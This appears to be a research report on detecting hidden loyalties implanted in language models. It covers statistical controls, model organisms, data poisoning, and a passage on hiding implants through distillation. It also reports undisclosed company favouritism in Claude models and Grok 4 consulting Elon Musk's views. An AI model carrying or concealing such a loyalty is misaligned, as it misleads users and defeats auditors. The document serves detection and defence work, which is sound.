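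How much control fine-tunes vary depends heavily on their starting checkpoint. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes and gave each resulting model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order. They measured how often each of the 150 models complied with each of about 3,200 harmful requests. Compliance rates correlated at 0.984 between two versions of the same pretrained model, but at only 0.811 when the pretraining seed also differed. Controls built on a different pretraining run from the suspect model's would therefore vary too much, which could hide a real implant.

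Knowing the pretraining seed doesn't help much either, so the auditor needs the actual checkpoint. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same seed on different hardware, the result agreed with the original only slightly more than a run with a new seed did.

The way the controls are trained also matters. *How to train your model organism* (2026) re-examined two published collections of model organisms, including *The Model Organism Lottery*, which also compares models trained in different ways. The training method substantially affected how natural the models scored, even when the planted behaviour was equally frequent. Some models trained on synthetic documents had unusual activations caused by the method. If the controls were trained on chat transcripts and the suspect partly on documents, an auditor might mistake such a difference for a planted behaviour.

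The choice of data sample is easier to overlook. Suppose the excess varies by 0.03 with the order of examples and by 0.04 with the choice of examples, for a combined spread of 0.05. If all the controls use one sample, their spread is only 0.03. A clean suspect trained on another sample would typically be about 0.064 from their average, more than twice their spread, and could easily be mistaken for a model with a hidden loyalty. Drawing a new sample from the same pool for each control avoids this.

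### How much chance alone changes a model

Post-training seeds can matter more than a correlation of 0.984 suggests. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five fine-tunes that differed only in their seed. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found significant variation in both average performance and individual predictions, so the suspect's answer to a single prompt is weak evidence.

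Some effects of training appear only with certain random seeds. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow bad examples starts to misbehave in many other situations, and found it consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. If an innocent shift towards some company appeared in one run out of four, three controls would miss it 42% of the time. Most studies use fewer than three runs. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which measured cognitive biases across three seeds, notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

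Pretraining seeds can also change a measured bias. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), a set of reproductions of the language model BERT, one seed scored a statistically significant 0.203 higher than another on a measure of gender bias. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes in *PolyPythias* and also saw large variation in gender bias, which they suspect mostly reflects unreliable tests. An auditor can check for this by measuring the excess again on a second set of prompts. If the same models score high both times, the variation is in the models.

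Accuracy was generally consistent across these 50 runs, but two of the largest models were outliers, and training loss had spiked in both of their runs. So a clean run can occasionally go wrong in a way that makes the model look odd, and the null distribution may have more extreme values than a normal distribution would have.

None of these studies measured how a model's treatment of named companies or politicians varies between seeds. The spread of 0.05 used below is invented, and an auditor would have to measure the actual spread.

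### Controls that inherit the loyalty

A control trained on the developer's own data matches the suspect most closely, but that data may be the source of the loyalty. Training a clean model on Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations, for example, would probably produce another loyal model. If the suspect's excess is 0.45 and the excess in these controls ranges from 0.38 to 0.50, the suspect looks normal.

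Removing suspicious examples first may not be enough. The cat-loving model described earlier picked up its preference from another model's number sequences through subliminal learning. If a loyal model generated part of the training data, readers and keyword filters might find nothing to remove.

The auditor can choose between several kinds of control, each of which can expose different implants.

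| Training data for the controls | Implants that can stand out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own data | Those added some other way, such as an undisclosed training stage or an edit to the weights | Every control inherits a loyalty that came from the data |
| Independent data of the same kind | Those in the developer's data as well | Innocent differences between the datasets can look like an implant |
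| The developer's data, leaving out a different part each time | Those that came from one part of the data | Every control inherits a loyalty spread over all the parts |

Suppose the developer bought conversations from ten suppliers, one of which poisoned its share. If the developer trained ten controls, each without a different supplier's data, nine would have the hidden loyalty and one would not. The supplier left out of that one would be the poisoner. These controls are no longer exactly exchangeable with the suspect, which learned from all ten suppliers, but a large effect should still be visible.

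The average of the controls is also useful. If they all favour one company by about 0.45 relative to similar companies, something in the data caused this. It may be a deliberate attempt to instil loyalty or just a lot of good press, but the auditor now knows which company to search for in the data.

### Ranking the suspect among the controls

Suppose the controls' excess for our company has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The suspect's excess of 0.15 is then three standard deviations above the mean. If the excess is normally distributed among clean models, the probability that a clean model would exceed 0.15 is 0.00135.

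That seems convincing if the auditor suspected this company from the start. But if the company is one of 500 candidates, on average about $500 \times 0.00135 \approx 0.7$ of them would exceed three standard deviations by chance. If the candidates vary independently, a suspect model with no hidden loyalty has about a 50% chance of producing at least one such result.

These figures also depend on the auditor knowing the spread exactly. Five controls give only a rough estimate of it, and repeating the calculation with a $t$ distribution to account for that uncertainty gives about 13 chance results among 500 candidates.

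Ranks avoid both the normal curve and the estimated spread. If $b$ of the $K$ controls are at least as extreme as the suspect, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{K + 1}.$$

A clean suspect is exchangeable with the control models, so it is equally likely to have any rank among the $K+1$ models and ranks first with probability $1/(K+1)$.

Using $b/K$ instead is dangerous because it can give p-values of exactly zero, which no correction for multiple testing can remove. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of a researcher who tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 random permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 get a p-value of zero. With 19 controls and 500 innocent entities, about 25 entities would too.

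Testing many entities can require an impractical number of controls. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, so an auditor who tests 500 entities at an overall level of 5% can flag an entity only if its p-value is at most $0.05/500 = 0.0001$. With $K$ controls, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(K+1)$, so the auditor would need at least 9,999 controls.

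### Comparing each model's largest score

The max-statistic method reduces this to 19. The auditor takes each model's largest score over all the entities and checks whether the suspect's is unusually large compared with the controls'. This works because, as the brain-imaging paper *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a set of tests contains a false positive exactly when its largest score crosses the threshold.

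Write $E_{k,e}$ for the excess of entity $e$ in model $k$, where model 0 is the suspect. The auditor computes

$$z_{k,e} = \frac{E_{k,e} - \bar E_e}{s_e}, \qquad M_k = \max_e z_{k,e}, \qquad p = \frac{1 + \#\{k \ge 1 : M_k \ge M_0\}}{K+1}.$$

Here $\bar E_e$ and $s_e$ are the mean and standard deviation of the entity's excess across all $K+1$ models. The auditor can use the absolute value of $z$ to catch unusual hostility as well.

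With 19 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 5%, however many entities are on the list. In general, rejecting anything at level $\alpha$ requires at least $1/\alpha$ sets of scores, including the original (Hemerik 2026, *Multiple Testing*). If the suspect has the highest score of any model, the auditor flags every entity whose score in the suspect exceeds the highest control score. The auditor can then remove these entities from every model's scores and repeat the comparison, which sometimes flags more entities.

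Because the max-statistic method compares whole models, it also accounts for correlations between entities, whereas Bonferroni has to allow for the worst case. In one of Hemerik's examples, the sequential max-statistic method rejected 74 hypotheses and a sequential version of Bonferroni rejected 53.

*Max-Rank* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2023) points out that the method requires directly comparable statistics. If scores for little-known companies vary by 0.20 between runs and scores for famous ones by 0.02, a little-known company will nearly always have the largest raw excess, and a loyalty to a famous one will go unnoticed. Dividing each excess by $s_e$ puts the scores on a common scale.

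The standardisation also has to treat all the models alike, so $\bar E_e$ and $s_e$ include the suspect. If they were calculated from the controls alone, each control would help set the scale for its own score, which would keep that score small, while the suspect's score would have no such limit. With 19 controls and 500 entities whose values are independent and normally distributed, a clean suspect's largest score would typically be about 3.4, compared with 2.6 for a control. The suspect's largest score would be higher than that of every control about four times in five, when this should happen only once in twenty.

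Including the suspect when calculating the spread makes the test valid but weaker, because an implanted loyalty increases the spread that the auditor divides by. In our example, the company's score drops from 3.0 to about 2.4. A clean model's largest score over 500 entities is typically about 2.6, so the suspect wouldn't stand out. The company's excess would have to be about 0.24 for the suspect to score higher than all 19 controls.

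More controls would lower the threshold, but only to about 0.19 for 500 entities. With 25 entities it could fall to just over 0.14, and an excess of 0.15 would exceed it. A short list therefore helps a lot, provided that the auditor chooses it without looking at the suspect's scores. If the auditor tested all 500 entities, kept the five highest and then corrected for only five tests, the false alarms would return.

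The max-statistic method also loses power when scores for different entities follow different kinds of distribution. In simulations reported in *New methods for multiple testing in permutation inference* (2019), it did worse than its alternatives when the noise was largest in places without a real effect. Replacing each score with its rank among the models before taking the maximum would not help with only 20 models, because each would rank first on about 25 of the 500 entities by chance, and nearly all of them would tie. A related method based on the smallest p-value had no power in the same simulations.

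Finally, with 19 controls, the suspect must outscore every one to reach a p-value of 5%, so a single outlier could hide a real loyalty. Two of the 50 runs that van der Wal and colleagues compared were outliers. If control runs were outliers as often, a set of 19 would include at least one more than half the time. With 99 controls, four can outscore the suspect and the p-value is still 5%.

### Shadow models in earlier security research

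Security researchers have long trained extra models, called shadow models or reference models, to learn what a normal one looks like. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned, or backdoored, shadow models for each task. They then trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their outputs on ten specially chosen inputs. Its average AUROC was above 0.97 on tasks involving images, speech, electricity use and film reviews.

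Xu and colleagues also trained the classifier on clean models alone, so that it had to flag any model that looked different from them. This is closer to what a loyalty auditor would do with control fine-tunes. The classifier was nearly perfect on one of the electricity tests but no better than guessing on film reviews, and they couldn't explain the difference.

This shows that a model can hide a backdoor without looking unusual overall. An entity audit has an advantage here because it only has to test whether the model treats one of the listed entities unusually well. Still, the auditor could follow Xu and colleagues and plant a loyalty in a few extra copies. If the test misses the planted loyalty, its failure to find one in the suspect is weak evidence that the suspect has none.

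The shadow models were much less accurate than the models they were used to check, because they learned from far less data. On one image task, their accuracy was 39%, compared with 61% for the clean target models. The method still worked, which is encouraging for anyone who can't train full-size controls. But these were tiny networks that took about 12 seconds each to train, and the whole preparation took about 14 hours on one graphics card.

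Language models take much more compute to train. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained reference models to find out whether a given text had been part of a model's training data. They did this for models of up to 1 billion parameters and describe the need for many reference models as the main obstacle to testing larger ones. Attacks that saved compute by avoiding that need had proved unreliable.

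### Making the controls cheaper

For a large commercial model, building 19 controls means repeating the post-training 19 times. An auditor who suspects only the last stage and trusts the checkpoint just before it can spend less by using that checkpoint as the reference. Each control then has to repeat only the last stage, and the exchangeability assumption is as plausible as before. The other ways to save money all weaken that assumption.

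| Substitute | What it does to the assumption |
|---|---|
| Low-rank adapters instead of full training | The controls may drift less than the suspect did, or in different directions |
| A smaller model from the same family | The spread may depend on size, and the auditor can't compare activations directly |
| Less training data or fewer steps | The controls have had less time to drift |
| The developer's existing runs | The recipes differ, and the developer may have released the suspect because it was unusual |

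Controls that drift too little cause false alarms. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 among low-rank controls but would be 0.05 with full training. A clean suspect with an excess of 0.10 would then appear to be 3.3 standard deviations from normal instead of 2. Low-rank controls may also learn different things from the data than fully trained ones would. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes subliminal learning to low-rank adapters. If that is right, these controls could pick up a hidden preference that full training on the same data would not pass on. But the paper also notes that the effect occurs reliably in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, whose training method isn't public.

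Some evidence suggests that small models can show how much seeds matter in larger ones. Chang and colleagues ran their comparison on models with 150 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. When only the post-training seed differed, the correlation stayed between 0.981 and 0.988 at all three sizes. But they measured compliance with harmful requests, so this is only weak evidence about entity preferences in a much larger model.

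Developers often train several versions of a model before choosing one, and the rejected versions may serve as controls with little extra work because they went through nearly the same process. However, an insider who tampered with the shared data or code would have affected them too. Choosing one version over the others can also create innocent differences. If the developer picked the version that gave the most confident business advice, that version may well recommend certain companies more often than the rejected ones do.

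In a few cases, researchers can get exchangeable copies without training anything. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tests whether two models were trained independently by simulating copies of them, which gives exact p-values under certain assumptions about the training. The tests correctly identified all the related pairs among 21 open models. A loyalty audit has no obvious equivalent, because nobody knows how to calculate what a model would have looked like after the same training without the loyalty.

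An auditor who has to use cheap controls can test them against full clean runs, and two or three would be enough to start. If the largest score from each clean run is higher than the largest score from any cheap control, the cheap controls vary too little, and the suspect's high rank among them is not evidence of hidden loyalty.

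## Whether an implant stands out among ordinary post-training changes

Even with good controls, an auditor can find an implant only if it is large enough relative to everything else that training changed. Instruction tuning teaches a chat format and a style of answering, preference training changes tone and recommendations, and reinforcement learning changes how the model works through tasks. According to *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), models can also pick up unintended accidental correlations, overdone styling and sycophancy, because developers can learn little from a single reward score about what a model picks up from their data. Most model organisms lack this background of other changes, since researchers plant the behaviour in a short extra run at the end.

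Suppose post-training shifts the activations by a vector $o$ on every text, and an implant adds a perpendicular vector $u$ on the fraction $p$ of texts about its principal. The implant's share of the total squared change is

$$\frac{p\lVert u\rVert^2}{\lVert o\rVert^2 + p\lVert u\rVert^2}.$$

If $o$ has length 10, $u$ has length 2 and one text in 100 is about the principal, the share is 0.04%. A general method that ranks changes by size would be unlikely to find the implant. Comparing the principal with similar entities cancels $o$, so $u$ only has to stand out from the ordinary changes specific to each entity. If those have a typical length of 0.5, $u$ is four times as long.

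The entity comparison therefore depends on how much ordinary training changes the way a model treats individual entities. The change can be large, as Parikh found when preference training altered which brands models recommended.

### A taste for Italian food inside real preference training

In *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues planted behaviours against this kind of background. They built 61 model organisms, which are models with a planted behaviour, from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, each with about a billion parameters. The organisms either treated eight false facts about baking cakes as true, brought up submarines in conversations about the military, or favoured Italian food.

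The food preference is the closest of these to an entity implant, because the models favour the dishes of one country, Italy, when a user asks about food. But it is harmless, and nobody trained the models to hide it or to help Italy in any other way.

OLMo's developers published its training data, so the experimenters could plant the preference inside the original preference-training stage, which has 378,301 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They searched these for conversations about food and had a language model rewrite the preferred answers to work in Italian food, leaving the rejected answers unchanged. This changed roughly 4,500 pairs, or about 1.2%. They then ran the whole stage from the checkpoint before it, so the model learned the preference along with everything else in that stage. They call this integrated training.

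The other six methods planted the behaviour afterwards in a separate run, using preference training (DPO), transcript distillation or synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the Italian preference in OLMo, these runs needed only 224 to 3,904 examples. All seven methods updated all of the model's weights, whereas most other model organisms were trained with low-rank adapters.

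A stronger behaviour is presumably easier to find, so the experimenters tuned each run until the organisms showed the behaviour about equally often on validation prompts. The table gives the rates on 435 separate test prompts.

| Behaviour in OLMo | Original model | Integrated training | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
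| Submarines | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |

The match is looser than it looks for Italian food. The increases over the original model's 3.0% range from 6.2 to 11.5 points, so the largest is nearly twice the smallest. The submarine row omits the two organisms trained on synthetic documents because their ordinary answers revealed the behaviour.

### Four ways of reading the change

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Szablewski and colleagues gave it the activation differences from 20 prompts unrelated to the planted behaviour. A second language model, which wasn't told the behaviour, read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what training had changed. It made 240 guesses per organism. A lenient judge accepted any guess on the right topic, and a stricter one applied criteria specific to the behaviour. The reported accuracy averages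 the two judges' results, so some of it may come from guesses such as "food" that never mention Italy.

To steer the organism, they added the average activation difference to its activations while it answered 20 unrelated requests. As before, a model that didn't know the behaviour had to guess it, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5.

The logit lens translated the average difference into tokens. A judge that knew the behaviour marked which of the top 100 tokens were relevant, and the score was their total probability. The Jacobian lens works the same way but corrects for how the model's representations change between layers. Because the judge knew the behaviour in advance, a good score on either lens shows that evidence is present but doesn't show that an auditor would recognise it.

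The experimenters collected the differences for steering and both lenses on 10,000 ordinary chat conversations. They did not remove conversations about food, baking or war, so some of them could have triggered the behaviour.

### How much the training method mattered

Integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest oracle and steering scores in almost every family and on both base models. Its average oracle accuracy was 10.8%, compared with 41.1% across all trained organisms.

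The logit lens gave a less consistent picture. The table shows the highest score from any of three layers in OLMo.

| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0.20% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
| DPO, mixed with unrelated data | 0.03% | 1.9% | 9.5% |
| DPO, unmixed | 0.07% | 0.9% | 20.8% |
| Transcripts, mixed | 0.01% | 0.10% | 16.2% |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.09% | 68.7% |
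| Synthetic documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.12% | Excluded |
| Synthetic documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.04% | Excluded |

Each column has a different most readable method. Two submarine organisms show the behaviour at similar rates, 80.5% and 75.2%, but the lens picks it up twenty times more strongly in one than in the other. An auditor who tested the lens only on the organism trained on transcripts would expect far too much from it.

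Integrated training scored highest for Italian food, at 2.4%. The paper's main text treats this as a counterexample to the general pattern, but the score comes from the middle layer, where readings for this behaviour didn't rise above the noise, according to an appendix. On the two later layers, the integrated organism scores 0.27%, which is still second of seven.

To estimate the noise, Szablewski and colleagues applied each behaviour's judge to model organisms with a different behaviour. A judge looking for submarines should find nothing in a cake model, so anything it finds is noise. For the oracles, the noise floor was at most 6.4% at the middle layer and zero at the later one. For Italian food on the logit lens, the floor may be too high, because the cake models also favour food words.

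The noise floor doesn't measure variation between random seeds. To check that variation, the experimenters retrained the seven OLMo cake organisms with the data in two other orders, and most scores barely changed. This makes it less likely that the large differences between training methods are due to chance. However, the cake facts were hard to read whatever the data order, so the scores had little room to vary, and the experimenters didn't repeat the test for Italian food.

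Retraining the submarine organisms on fully synthetic conversations instead of rewritten real ones also made them harder to read with every method tried. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect in these experiments, though it reliably weakened the trace in Minder and colleagues' work.

### Models that look more natural can be easier to read

A retest of 19 of the OLMo organisms complicates the conclusion these results might suggest, that more realistic organisms are harder to read. In *How to train your model organism*, logit-lens scores were higher for organisms that had kept more of the original model's abilities. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge and 0.61 with a test of chat quality. One pair of cake organisms showed the behaviour equally often, but one of them had begun to repeat itself in ordinary chat. The lens found more relevant tokens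 in the other, which still chatted normally.

The same paper retrained 80 organisms from another collection with DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. The logit lens improved most at revealing the planted rule in the organisms whose abilities recovered most.

Training damage can therefore hide a behaviour from some tools. But the correlation doesn't prove that preserved ability makes a behaviour readable, because the training method affects both. For Italian food, the three organisms trained with DPO scored well above the other four on the lens.

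### Passing the behaviour through another model

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 student models by distillation. A teacher model with the planted behaviour answered prompts on the relevant subject, and a clean model of the other architecture was trained on those answers. For half of the students, the training data also included the teacher's answers to general prompts. Using a different architecture from the teacher's avoided subliminal learning.

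| Organisms | Average oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained directly, all seven methods | 41.1% |
| Trained directly, integrated only | 10.8% |
| Students of teachers trained on transcripts | 28.9% |
| Students of teachers trained on synthetic documents | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers trained with DPO in a separate run | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

Readability was close to the noise floor for students of DPO teachers, even though the experimenters had tuned the students to show the behaviour as often as their teachers. One possible explanation is that much of other organisms' readability comes from the odd style of their training data. A student learns from text in its teacher's normal style, so it would not pick up that oddness.

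An integrated run took about four hours on four H100 processors, while a separate run took about half an hour on a single A100. Hiding a behaviour from these tools through distillation therefore takes little compute. An attacker could do the same by training a separate loyal model, having it answer ordinary questions and slipping the answers into the target's training data.

Distillation doesn't always hide the behaviour. Some teacher models were given only a prompt instruction, with no special training, and their students' behaviour was among the easiest to identify. These students also showed the behaviour more often on unrelated prompts, which may explain why.

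### Comparing with an ancestor or a sibling

An ancestor is a checkpoint from which the suspect's training continued. For OLMo, the experimenters used the checkpoint saved just before preference training. A sibling is a model that went through the same ordinary training as the suspect, but in a separate run and without the planted behaviour. The experimenters made one by repeating the normal preference stage with the data in a different order. A sibling is a single control fine-tune, in the previous section's terms, that the auditor uses as the reference.

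Let $o$ be the average effect of ordinary preference training, $u$ the effect of the implant, and $\varepsilon$ the random deviation of one run. The two comparisons give

$$h^S - h^{\text{ancestor}} = o + u + \varepsilon_S, \qquad h^S - h^{\text{sibling}} = u + \varepsilon_S - \varepsilon_B.$$

Comparing with the sibling removes the ordinary change but adds the random deviation of a second run, $\varepsilon_B$. If the deviations are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the noise variance doubles. Averaging $K$ siblings would reduce it to $(1 + 1/K)\sigma^2$. A sibling should therefore help when the ordinary change is large compared with the variation between runs.

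Using the single sibling as the reference did not clearly improve the results. Oracle and steering scores were often similar with either reference, and logit-lens scores differed widely without consistently favouring one. There may have been little to remove, since Minder and colleagues found that ordinary chat tuning leaves hardly any readable trace in the average difference. A sibling could still help in an entity comparison, where the auditor wants to remove the ordinary change in how the model treats one company.

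Neither reference was the exact checkpoint from which the six separate runs started. That checkpoint would have isolated the planted behaviour better, and most of the tests in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* used its equivalent. Using other references here may partly explain why even narrowly trained organisms were often hard to read. A real auditor will seldom have a checkpoint saved just before the suspect training began.

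### Other implants surrounded by ordinary training

A few other experiments have surrounded a planted behaviour with ordinary training, and some involved a named person or company.

| Experiment | Planted behaviour | Ordinary training around it | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger | Loyalty to a politician | Everyday chats, up to 31 for each poisoned one | Answers under black-box audit |
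| Hu and colleagues | A harmful command linked to a company's name | A complete, clean post-training | How often the agent issued the command |
| Talaei and colleagues | A preference for owls | A later mathematics stage | A small copy of the difference in outputs |

Lamerton and Roger's most diluted model is the closest example to a model with a secret loyalty. Poisoned conversations made up 3.125% of its data, compared with 1.2% of the pairs in the Italian food case. But the rest of its data was casual chat, and a single fine-tuning run on such data teaches an already trained assistant much less than real post-training does.

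Lamerton and Roger's simple backdoor makes the model declare love for the politician when given a fixed phrase. They also tested how often the model did this without the phrase, and the rate fell from 21% after about 1,000 training samples to 1% after 16,000. The model first learned the response and then learned to give it only after the phrase. If a loyalty develops in the same way, it may be most visible partway through training, and a checkpoint from that period would be a better place to look than the finished model. However, a loyalty takes far longer to learn than a fixed response and may develop differently.

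### Whether asking about the right entity would help

Success on narrow organisms may overstate what the methods can do. Results on the integrated and distilled organisms support this reading, as does Minder and colleagues' own warning that narrowly trained organisms may be poor stand-ins. Szablewski and colleagues don't consider even their integrated organisms fully realistic, and in an online summary of an earlier version of *The Model Organism Lottery*, they expected truly realistic training to give quite different results. This reading is well supported for open-ended searches that start without a suspect in mind. It has less support for tools that look for a known target, because the logit lens sometimes did better on organisms closer to the original model.

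Another reading is that the evidence is still in the model, and an auditor could recover it by asking about the right entity. The behaviour rates give this some support. The original OLMo model favoured Italian food on about 13 of the 435 test prompts, and the integrated organism did so on about 50. This is a shift of 1.4 in log-odds, more than nine times the 0.15 excess in the earlier company example. An auditor who had Italy on the list of candidates and thought to ask about food would have seen the change in the answers, without looking inside the model. The blinded oracle, which read activations from unrelated prompts, rarely identified the behaviour in integrated organisms.

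This argument is weaker for a secret loyalty, because the auditor usually doesn't know which prompts bring it out.

A side experiment by Szablewski and colleagues comes closer to testing a directed search inside the model. They used a published sparse autoencoder to look for latents that were more active in 12 of the Gemma organisms than in the ancestor. On 50 general prompts, only one organism exceeded the noise floor, and only slightly. They also tried 20 prompts about food or the military that didn't mention Italian dishes or submarines. On these, all five submarine organisms exceeded the noise floor on both measures, but only one of the seven Italian-food organisms exceeded it on even one measure.

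Choosing texts on the right subject helped a lot with a behaviour that appeared in about three-quarters of relevant answers, but hardly at all with one that appeared in about a tenth. Loyalties are probably more like the second behaviour, at least on prompts where the principal has little to gain. The noise estimates are rough because each is based on only seven scores.

No one has yet tested the full entity comparison in this way, although the organisms are public. Researchers could put Italian, French, Mexican and Thai dishes into the same sentences and decisions, and check whether the integrated organism has moved further towards the Italian ones than expected from its ancestor and siblings. Training 19 siblings as controls would take about 300 H100-hours, at 16 hours each. The whole original study used about 190 H100-hours and 60 A100-hours, so an academic group could run this test. It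 would show whether an entity comparison can find a preference that the general methods mostly miss.

### From one billion parameters to frontier models

These numbers are unlikely to carry over to a frontier model, which is hundreds of times larger than the small models tested. Even between OLMo and Gemma, which are the same size, the training methods that were easiest to read differed, most clearly for the cake facts.

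Models this small also probably can't support strategic loyalty, the behaviour that matters most. A model with a billion parameters can learn to recommend risotto, but strategic loyalty requires working out what would benefit the principal in a new situation. That reasoning might leave additional traces, or it might rely on abilities the reference already has and leave very few.

Integrated training altered a single stage, and nobody planted these behaviours during instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Szablewski and colleagues expect that the earlier a behaviour is planted, the harder it would be to detect, because it would become more entangled with everything the model learns later. A frontier developer's post-training is also longer and more varied than OLMo's preference stage, so more ordinary change could obscure an implant.

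The few experiments run at several model sizes don't suggest that larger models are automatically safer or easier to audit. Minder and colleagues could tell what narrowly fine-tuned test models of up to 32 billion parameters had been trained on. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger implanted was about as selective at 32 billion parameters as at 1.5 billion, and it changed everyday answers very little at any size. Neither study placed its implant inside a full post-training run, so how size affects detection in that setting is unknown.

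## Deciding whether a flagged entity is a hidden loyalty

Suppose an audit flags one company, and the suspect's score for it is higher than any control fine-tune's. This is unlikely to be chance, so something in the suspect's training probably changed how it treats the company. The change may not be a loyalty, because ordinary training changes how models treat particular names for many reasons. The auditor should check these reasons first.

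### Innocent reasons for a change around one name

| Possible reason | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The model learned its own name and maker | The favour moves to another company when the system prompt gives the model another identity |
| The developer has a policy on politicians or living people | The policy exists in writing, and the model treats everyone it covers the same way |
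| The model learned new facts | The difference disappears when both models get the facts in the prompt |
| The developer licensed content about the entity | The shift starts when that content enters training, and other entities it covers shift too |
| One source is over-represented in the training data | Controls trained without that source don't show the shift |

An audit is especially likely to flag the model's developer, because developers teach their models who made them. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open model, lists self-identity data as part of its fine-tuning mix and gives the share of conversations that include a prompt about the model's identity. An auditor with records like these can confirm that the developer was flagged because of ordinary identity training. Even a small amount of this training can affect what a model says about its developer. According to *Chunky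 Post-Training* (2026), the open model Tülu 3 sometimes claims that its maker, Ai2, also built other companies' models. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts in its training data taught it who it was.

Changing the identity a model is given is a good test because its favouritism often changes to match. When Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was ChatGPT, it favoured OpenAI over Google on 98% of items in their word task. When they told it that it was a competing model, this fell to 10%. They also told models that they were Kingo, a fictional assistant, and the models then favoured Kingo's maker, Ramp AI, which nobody could have trained them to serve because it is fictional too.

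This kind of favour can affect practical advice. For *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years, in prompts that mentioned a possible investment in an AI company. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The Claude models often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed its effect on their estimate. The biases were often small, and the study doesn't show that anyone trained them in on purpose. An auditor who found the same pattern would have found real, partly undisclosed favouritism, but could not yet call it a hidden loyalty.

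A policy that treats everyone equally can still look like favouritism. If a developer trains its model not to insult living people, its answers will change most for the people the reference model insulted most. A controversial politician may then appear to gain far more than the matched politicians. The auditor can check whether the politician's equally controversial opponents gained as much.

If new facts explain the change, it should appear only in decisions where those facts matter. A successful product is a good reason to recommend a company's products more often, but not to take its side in a dispute with its employees. Licensed content is harder to identify as the cause from answers alone, because a newspaper archive may shift the model's treatment of hundreds of people at once. The developer's data records would show when the archive entered training, and the auditor could train control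 models without it.

Over-represented sources can favour a state or its leaders. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that commercial models answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English. An auditor can measure how common such sources are by matching training data against known state-media articles. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) did this for web data, using a collection of 118 million articles, and found that state media made up as much as 17.8% of the data in one language, Uyghur. The developer may have done nothing wrong in such a case, but the state may still have intended to influence models. Waight and colleagues argue that states now have more reason to use their control of the media this way.

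An innocent reason may also explain only part of a change. Suppose controls trained on the same identity data show an average excess of 0.40 log-odds in favour of the developer, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A suspect model with an excess of 0.45 is unremarkable, but if its excess is 0.90, most of the extra 0.50 still needs an explanation. An insider who wanted a model to serve the company's chief executive could hope that everyone would attribute the whole excess to ordinary identity training.

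### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's views

In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up what Elon Musk thought before answering a controversial question. In the blog post *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on the first attempt. He asked the model which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, and told it to answer in one word. It searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, wrote in its visible reasoning that his stance "could provide context, given his influence", and answered "Israel".

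The behaviour wasn't consistent. Another user who asked the same question saw the model search for Grok's own earlier statements and answer "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model ran several searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that the model also searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

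The system prompt that Willison obtained from the model included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides, but none to consult Musk. His best guess was that the model could identify xAI as its developer and Musk as xAI's owner, so it searched for Musk's opinion when someone asked for its own. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from the model's "independent analysis". Two days earlier, it had said that it was also working on a fix to the underlying model.

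One named person did have special influence over the model's answers, and an entity comparison might well have flagged him. But this can happen without anyone training the model to do it, if the model has information about who owns its maker and uses the owner's opinions in place of its own. The effect of changing "you" to "one" fits this explanation, as do Lehr and colleagues' experiments, in which a new identity was enough to change which company a model favoured.

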